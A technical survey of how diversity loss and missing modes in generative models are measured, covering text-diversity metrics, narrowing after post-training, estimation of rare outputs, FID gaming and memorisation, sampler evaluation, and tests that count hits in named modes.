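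### Measuring variety in text

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It embeds both with a language model, sorts the embeddings into bins with k-means, and computes the fraction of each collection that falls in each bin. These fractions form two distributions, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones, and R = λP + (1 − λ)Q is a mixture of the two. For each λ between 0 and 1, the method plots exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), usually with c = 5. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if P and Q are identical.

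In the two-cluster example, if B has 1% of the data, omitting it lowers MAUVE only from 1 to 0.999, even when B has its own bin. Evaluators also usually pool one text per prompt, so a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could score well as long as its answers differed between prompts.

The Vendi score needs no reference. It starts from a matrix K of the similarities between n samples, with 1 for identical samples and 0 for entirely dissimilar ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

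exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the score as the effective number of dissimilar outputs. With four identical samples, every entry of K is 1, so K/4 has one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. With four entirely dissimilar samples, all four eigenvalues are 1/4, and the score is exp(ln 4) = 4.

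| Four samples | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.7 | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 2.2 |
| All entirely dissimilar | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

The third row is closest to real text, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and style. Sixteen answers with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score only 3.9, even if each expressed a different idea. The score also barely changes when a rare mode is lost. If all samples within a cluster are identical and clusters A and B are completely different, losing B when it holds 1% of the data lowers the score from 1.06 to 1.00.

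In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count distinct answers instead. They treat two answers as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other, so changing the characters' names does not make a story new. They labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to group ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of another 100 pairs. Errors of this size can distort the count considerably. If the classifier wrongly matched a fifth of the pairs that are not equivalent, it would count ten entirely different answers as about 5.5 distinct ones on average.

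Most of the 20 models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored well below that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 distinct answers and GPT-4o 2.9. The much smaller Llama 3.2-1B averaged 6.7, but many of its answers were poor. On a second score, which credits only new answers and weights them by quality, Llama 3.2-1B got 2.8 out of 10 and GPT-4o got 3.3. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would get 2.2.

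### Evidence of narrowing

A base model, trained only to continue text, usually becomes an assistant through three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a reward more likely.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The Think version learned from step-by-step solutions written by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

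| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On story writing it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an automated judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were more alike in content, so a metric that counts different phrases would have shown an increase in variety.

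*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The paper defines variety in poems as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. This variety was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

Different models may also converge on the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

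Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison because they usually answer different requests. Using the original models' answers, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models converge, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

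The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the answers shows two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original project's answers, and found rivers in 90.2%, weaving in 3.3%, and many other rare comparisons. The plot had made one dominant mode with a long tail look like two modes. Because the rare metaphors were still present, this is severe concentration, not complete dropping.

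Neither study has human answers to the same requests, so it isn't clear how much narrower the models are than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. In *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most leading models.

### When narrowing is an improvement

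Wrong answers add variety, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will often look less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Think solved 93%.

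Consistency can also be valuable, for example in medical or legal advice. *NoveltyBench* gives the example of asking which car is best to buy. One person asked repeatedly would probably give the same answer each time, but a group of people would name many cars. Whether a model should always recommend the same car depends on whether it is meant to behave like one adviser or represent a population.

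Loss of variety is harmful when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model.

### Competing explanations

One explanation concerns the objective used in reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards good answers but subtracts a penalty, β times the reverse KL divergence from a reference model, to keep the trained model close to it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the distribution that maximises this objective:

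G(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time.

| Reward for B compared with A | β | B's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 1% |
| 0.01 lower | 0.01 | 0.37% |
| 0.01 lower | 0.001 | 0.00005% |
| 0.01 higher | 0.001 | 99.6% |

With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a tiny difference in reward determines almost the whole distribution. With equal rewards, B stays at 1%, so the objective does not make a rare correct answer more common, but it also does not explain why one would disappear. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

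*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities do stay above zero, but this offers little protection in practice. In the third row of the table, an evaluator would need millions of samples to see B once.

Other analyses propose different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and holds that the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot represent the ideal distribution. For these models, a weak penalty favours whichever achievable distribution gives the most correct answers, even if it is very narrow. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) points to the use of reverse KL in the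 penalty, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that the penalty's strength and the differences in reward matter more than the direction of the KL.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead blame the preference data, because people tend to favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to prefer the helpfulness of the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of that probability, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, and B's share falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

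The largest loss in Think and Tulu 3 came during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning comes before the preference and reinforcement stages, so neither preference data nor the reinforcement objective directly explains this loss. Karouzos and colleagues link it to narrow training data, since Think learned from only two models. Both had already gone through reinforcement learning, so Think may have inherited some of their narrowness. Comparing Think with Instruct does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues identify the role markers that chat systems place around a prompt as another possible cause.

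### Recovering variety with a different prompt

An answer that a model rarely gives to one prompt may be common under another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. The method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On the Tulu 3 poems, it kept variety at around 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompts.

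Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once, using simple questions and up to 100 answers. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

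In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched human variety when researchers repeatedly asked for a different answer and let the models see their earlier ones. A general instruction to be original helped only slightly. In a study by Schaeffer and colleagues, the strongest reworded prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the effective number of ideas.

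### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An evaluator who knows which output to look for can use the model's probabilities to measure how rare it is, without sampling until it appears. The probability of one exact wording is only a lower limit on the probability of a behaviour, though, because most behaviours can be worded in many ways.

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event B by drawing samples from a distribution q that makes B more common than it is under the original distribution p, then weighting each sample by p/q. If B has a probability of 0.1% under p and 50% under q, each occurrence of B counts as 0.002. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of B's probability has a relative standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million samples for the same precision.

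*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small models with one to four layers. The models always produced their most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs, whose tokens were drawn independently. Using 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, Wu and Hilton found outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

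Their importance sampling methods favour inputs that raise the target token's score. A second approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how often values drawn from it would produce the target. One version splits the internal values into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

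Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than activation extrapolation. However, importance sampling fails if it finds no input that triggers the output, and activation extrapolation depends on an independence assumption that may be false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, and that the independence assumption mainly causes overestimates. An estimate of zero is more dangerous than an overestimate in a safety test, because it suggests that the output cannot occur.

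In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model's answer to each query in an evaluation set shows a given behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries. If one query in n has a probability above Q(n), the method assumes that −ln Q(n) falls by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

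Suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, to 6.1 and then 4.1, the forecast is that one query in 10,000 exceeds a probability of 0.2% and one in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts must have been far off, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

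*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses estimates for individual queries to forecast the worst case among new ones. Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set.

Jones and colleagues note that each forecast uses only ten values, so it can depend heavily on which queries the evaluation included. Like any extrapolation from a tail, the forecast can also miss a separate, rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks.

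## How a missing mode survives a good score, and how to test for it

Evaluators often conclude that no mode is missing when a generator's score is at the noise floor, which is justified only if six assumptions hold. The table shows how a generator can lack cluster B and still score well when one of them fails.

| Assumption | How B can be missing if the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| The reference set contains the mode | If B has 0.1% of the data, 1,000 real examples include none from B 37% of the time |
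| The embedding separates the mode | If A and B have the same features, losing B changes no score |
| The statistic responds to the loss | Any generator with the right mean and covariance has a Fréchet distance of zero |
| The samples are large enough | With 50,000 samples and B at 0.1%, a calibrated Fréchet test detects the loss about 6% of the time |
| The generator did not copy the reference set | Copies of examples from A can score better than fresh real data |
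| Nobody tuned the generator to the metric | Training on a score can lower it without restoring B |

When an assumption fails, the generator may still be complete, but the good score is weak evidence that it is. How strongly a pass suggests that no mode is missing depends on the test's power. Suppose that the false alarm rate is 5% and that, before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a mode is missing. Passing a test with 95% power lowers that chance to 5%, while passing one with 6% power lowers it only to 49.7%.

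An incomplete reference set does further harm when developers use it to choose training data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records, so each filters synthetic data against its own partial collection. The filter tends to discard kinds of examples that the local collection lacks. For Gaussian data, the paper proves that repeating this selection shrinks the variance towards zero, even if each round adds to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Scoring against the same local collection would not reveal the loss of a mode missing from that collection.

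### Generators that copy their training data

Evaluators usually compute FID against the training set, so a program that outputs the training set gets a perfect score of 0. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, tested such a "copycat" on CIFAR-10, and it beat the best trained models even on FID computed against separate test images. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports a similar effect for MRI scans, where FID and MMD both improved as the share of copies grew. For the same reason, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary metric for models trained on only 4,096 faces.

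Copying can also hide a missing mode. In the unit-variance case with 2,048 features and 50,000 examples on each side, fresh real data have a Fréchet distance of about 42 from the reference set. A generator that repeats reference examples at random scores only about 21, because it reproduces the reference set's sampling errors. If B has 1% of the data and the generator leaves out the examples from B, its score rises by about 0.18. That is still about half the distance for fresh real data, which should itself raise suspicion.

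Using reference examples from outside the training set removes this advantage. However, if a model outputs each training example once, its output is then statistically identical to a fresh real sample, so evaluators also need a test for copying.

The Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) builds a penalty for copying into the score:

1. Compute features for the generated, training and test images.
2. Place a Gaussian on each generated image's features. The average of these Gaussians estimates the generator's density.
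3. Choose a separate width for each Gaussian so that the training images have the highest possible likelihood. If a generated image copies a training image, its Gaussian becomes extremely narrow, because that gives the copied image a huge density.
4. Compute the average log density of the test images. The narrow Gaussians contribute almost nothing there, so copying makes the result worse.

FLD is this average multiplied by −100/d, where d is the number of features, and shifted so that an ideal generator scores 0. Theis and colleagues found a similar density estimate unreliable on raw pixels. FLD uses features instead and fits each width separately, which may help, but the result on pixels is still a reason for caution.

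To test FLD, Jiralerspong and colleagues gradually replaced one model's samples with altered copies of training images. The gap between FLD on training images and on test images revealed the copying for every type of alteration. The same gap in FID was small and changed erratically.

Removing whole CIFAR-10 classes from the generated images also made FLD worse, but each class is a tenth of that dataset. The FLD paper describes the metric as essentially a rescaled estimate of forward KL, which implies that it responds very weakly to the loss of a rare mode. In 1,000 dimensions, omitting a mode would raise a perfectly estimated FLD by 0.044 if the mode has 1% of the data and by 0.004 if it has 0.1%. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 models in the paper scored between 4.58 and 24.22.

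Tests designed only to detect copying can give a positive result when a generator merely lacks variety. Meehan and colleagues proposed a widely used test in 2020 that checks whether generated examples lie closer to the training set than held-out real examples do. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) applied it to a generator that had never seen the training data. The data came from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, and the generator produced the same Gaussian with 0.7 times the spread. This is intra-mode collapse, but the test gave −9.8 on a standard normal scale, which would count as overwhelming evidence of copying. Points near the centre tend to be closer to real examples, whether or not the generator trained on those examples.

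Majhi and Bagchi instead measure how much closer the samples are to the training examples than to the held-out ones, then repeatedly shuffle which real examples are labeled "training". For the shrunken Gaussian, this permutation test gave a p-value of 0.91. They also tried both methods on small image generators, 4 of which copied at least a fifth of their samples and 24 of which copied almost nothing. The older test flagged 10 of those 24. A permutation test that counted only near-duplicates flagged all 4 copiers and none of the 24. It also detected the copies every time they planted ten among 500 samples from a model that did not copy.

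The number of copies depended heavily on the size of the training set. A diffusion model trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images produced 401 copies in 500 samples, while one trained on 1,000 images produced 2.

### Generators tuned to the metric

A developer can also train a generator directly on the score. Computing FID normally takes about 50,000 images, too many to process at every training step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by keeping running averages of the features' means and second moments, and adjusting the generator using only the newest batch of about 1,000 images.

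This lowered the FID of one small ImageNet generator from 3.31 to 0.81, and larger models reached 0.72. Real validation images score 1.68 against the same training set. The next table shows the small generator's Fréchet distance in six embeddings, divided by the validation images' distance.

| Embedding | Before tuning | After tuning on Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 |
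| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 |

After tuning, the generated images are closer to the training set than real images are in the Inception embedding, but not in the other five. In a further study, people still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator tested, which Yang and colleagues had tuned on three embeddings at once.

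These results show that an FID below that of real data does not prove that a generator matches the data. They are not evidence of a dropped mode. The strongest generator's recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 with tuning, and people preferred tuned generators to the originals.

Tuning to improve the score can also make images worse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* (2026). They froze a generator and optimised a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate run trained to minimise the Inception distance, that distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the distance in CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

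Developers may tune to a metric without intending to. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a version of FastGAN, pre-trained on ImageNet, that had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images as worse. Choosing among training runs has a similar but milder effect. Given the variation between runs that Dufour and colleagues measured, picking the best of 25 would lower FID by about 0.9 on average without any change to the method. The final evaluation should therefore use an embedding and a statistic that were not used in training or selection.

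### A category that keeps its share but loses its core

Counting samples per category avoids many of these problems, but a category can keep its share while its typical examples disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) observed this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, when they repeatedly retrained a generator on its own output. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rarer one, at 20%. In each of six rounds, they trained a new generator on 72 fresh real images and 56 images from the previous generator. They added noise to the previous generator's codes before decoding them into those 56 images.

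A classifier identified the bags. The researchers defined the core of the category as the images that the classifier scored as bags at least as strongly as the median real bag. Averaged over the rounds, the noise had opposite effects on the two regions:

| Share of the 56 generated images | Without the noise | With the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as bags | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| In the core | 6.5% | 2.8% |

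Noise pushed some T-shirts across the border into the bag region and scattered typical bags away from the core. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the new generator's images as bags, but the core had only 57.4% of its proper share, compared with 81.9% without the noise.

An evaluator who tracked only the number of bags would have missed the loss. The Fréchet distance in the classifier's features, a global metric, did reflect it, rising from 12.3 to 20.5. The image experiment with noise covered only one pair of classes and training sets of 128 images, so it does not show how common such losses are, but it is a good reason to count typical examples separately from the category as a whole.

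### Samplers with a known density but no reference data

In physics and Bayesian statistics, the target is often a formula for a density, known up to a constant, and no real samples exist. Developers train a sampler to draw from it and commonly judge the result by its effective sample size (ESS). Each draw x gets a weight w = p(x)/q(x), where p is the target's formula and q is the sampler's density. For n draws, the ESS as a fraction of n is

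(Σw)² / (n · Σw²).

The effective sample size divided by the number of draws is 1 when all the weights are equal, and 0.41 for four draws with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1. Unequal weights mean the sampler draws from some regions too rarely or too often. However, a region it never reaches contributes no weights.

Suppose the target is the two-cluster distribution and its total probability is known to be 1. The table shows what a feasible number of draws would typically give.

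| Sampler | ESS | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Produces B at a tenth of its proper rate | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Omits B | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Losing the last samples from B improves the ESS. By contrast, the average weight falls when a mode disappears but not when the proportions are wrong, because it estimates the total probability of the regions the sampler reaches. To use it, the evaluator also needs an independent estimate of the target's total, with a relative error smaller than the missing mode's share.

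Xu proves that a sampler has a high ESS if its density is close to the target's shape in the regions it covers, no matter how much of the target lies elsewhere. The sampler that scored 0.99 while missing 87% of the target is an example. Xu found the same problem in trained samplers that reached two of eight modes, which had an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97 but missed 78% to 87% of the probability. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) pairs ESS with a coverage score for this reason. The coverage score's reference points come from another sampling procedure, so it can detect a missing mode only if that procedure found it.

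Xu's "pre-flight check" searches the target's density directly. An optimiser climbs to a peak from each of many random starting points, and the height and curvature of each peak are used to estimate the probability mass around it. The evaluator then assigns each of the sampler's draws to the nearest peak and adds up the amounts by which peaks' shares of the draws fall below their estimated shares. For the generator that omits B, B's estimated share would be 1% and its share of the draws would be 0%, so the missing mass would be 1%.

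With 2.7% as much computation as training, the average error was about 0.001 on two of the three test problems and 0.018 on the third. Reducing the third problem's error to 0.0001 took 10.4% as much computation as training. The best competing method that estimated the target's total probability used 70% to 282% as much, with errors from 0.008 to 0.11.

These errors matter for rare modes. On the third problem, the check reported a missing mass of 9.8% with 256 starting points and 0.6% with 1,024, although nothing was missing. Errors of this size would hide the loss of a mode with 0.1% of the probability in the total, but counting the draws at each peak could still reveal it. Out of 40,000 draws, a correct sampler would produce about 40 from such a mode, and a sampler that omits it would produce none.

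The search can also miss a peak. If each start reaches it with probability α, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)^R, the same formula as for a reference set that misses a mode. A peak can hold a large share of the probability and still be hard for the optimiser to reach. Xu therefore checks whether using four times as many starts reveals new peaks, and whether many peaks were reached only once. Of 60 runs, 16 passed these checks, and 15 of those had an error of at most 0.01. A simpler version tracked the total probability found but not the number of peaks. It gave no warning in a run where both searches had found the same four of eight modes and the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

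No number of evaluations can prove that no peak is missing, because another could always lie far from every point examined. The check also becomes slow in high dimensions, and Xu estimates that at around 700 dimensions it would take as long as training. On a model of 13 interacting atoms, it was reliable only at temperatures so low that one arrangement held nearly all the probability, which left no collapse to detect.

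### Counting hits in named modes

When the evaluator knows which modes matter, the most direct test is to name them in advance and count how many real and generated examples fall in each. With 50,000 examples on each side, a mode with 0.1% of the data contains about 50 real examples and, if the generator omits it, no generated ones. This omission barely changes the Fréchet distance, but if the distributions agreed, the chance that all 50 examples in the mode would be real is about one in a quadrillion.

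The count also gives an upper bound on how often the generator produces the mode. If none of 50,000 samples hits the mode, the generator's rate is below 0.006% with 95% confidence, or 6% of the proper rate. If the generator produces the mode at half its proper rate, the expected count is 25 instead of 50, and the test detects the difference about nine times in ten.

These figures apply when the evaluator can recognise the mode without error. A classifier might instead find every example from B but also label some examples from A as B.

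| Share of A labelled as B | Real hits | Generated hits | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 550 | 500 | 45% |

Counting with a classifier that is 99% accurate on A therefore loses most of its advantage. A stricter threshold, or a person who checks the flagged examples, can restore it.

Generating samples usually takes little compute, so an evaluator can start with a small sample and draw more only when the result is unclear. In experiments with two-dimensional data, Zhang and colleagues first counted hits in 8,192 samples and computed exact binomial confidence limits for the generator's rate. If the limits included the lowest acceptable rate, they quadrupled the sample and tested again, up to 524,288 samples. They divided the permitted error among these tests, because repeated testing would otherwise raise the false alarm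 rate.

### Deleting known modes to measure power

An evaluator can find out whether a test would detect a missing mode by deleting one from real data:

1. Draw two separate sets of real examples, with the same sizes as the reference and generated sets.
2. Remove the named mode from one set and replace it with unused real examples of other kinds. Repeating examples already in the set could trigger the test by itself.
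3. Run the complete test, with the same embedding and settings as in the real evaluation.
4. Repeat with new draws. The share of runs that detect the deletion is the power. Runs without a deletion give the false alarm rate.

If all of 20 independent runs detect the deletion, the power is above 86% with 95% confidence. If none do, it is below 14%. Repeated draws from one small collection overlap, so they provide less information than independent runs.

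The deleted mode should be as rare as the mode of interest. A test that detects a missing tenth of the data may still miss a missing thousandth, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that kernel tests can miss the loss of half a cluster even when that half is far more than 0.1% of the data. Reducing the mode to half or a tenth of its proper rate, instead of deleting it, measures the test's power to detect partial dropping.

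Real data with one mode deleted are an easy test, because everything else matches. Jiralerspong and colleagues made the test harder by removing classes from the output of generators that produce images of a requested class, so the score has to respond to the missing classes despite the generator's other faults. For samplers, *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) recommends using artificial targets in which the evaluator can vary the dimension and the distance between modes, and checking whether the sampler recovers each mode's relative weight.

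### Combining targeted and global tests

Counting finds only the losses the evaluator thought to look for. A global test, such as a calibrated distance or a classifier test, can reveal an unexpected loss, as the Fréchet distance did in the retraining study. But nearly every generator differs from its data in some way, so a rejection alone doesn't show that a mode is missing. To check, the evaluator can use one part of the data to find regions where generated samples are scarce, then count how many held-out examples fall in those regions.

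The noise floor for a global test must come from sets of real data the same sizes as those in the evaluation. With Chen's CIFAR-10 features, an evaluator who applied the floor for 2,000 images a side to a 25,000-image evaluation would accept a generator with an FID of 20, ten times the correct floor. Readers can spot this error if the sample sizes and the range of real-data scores are reported. Reporting the test's power to detect a planted deletion also shows how rare a mode it could have detected.
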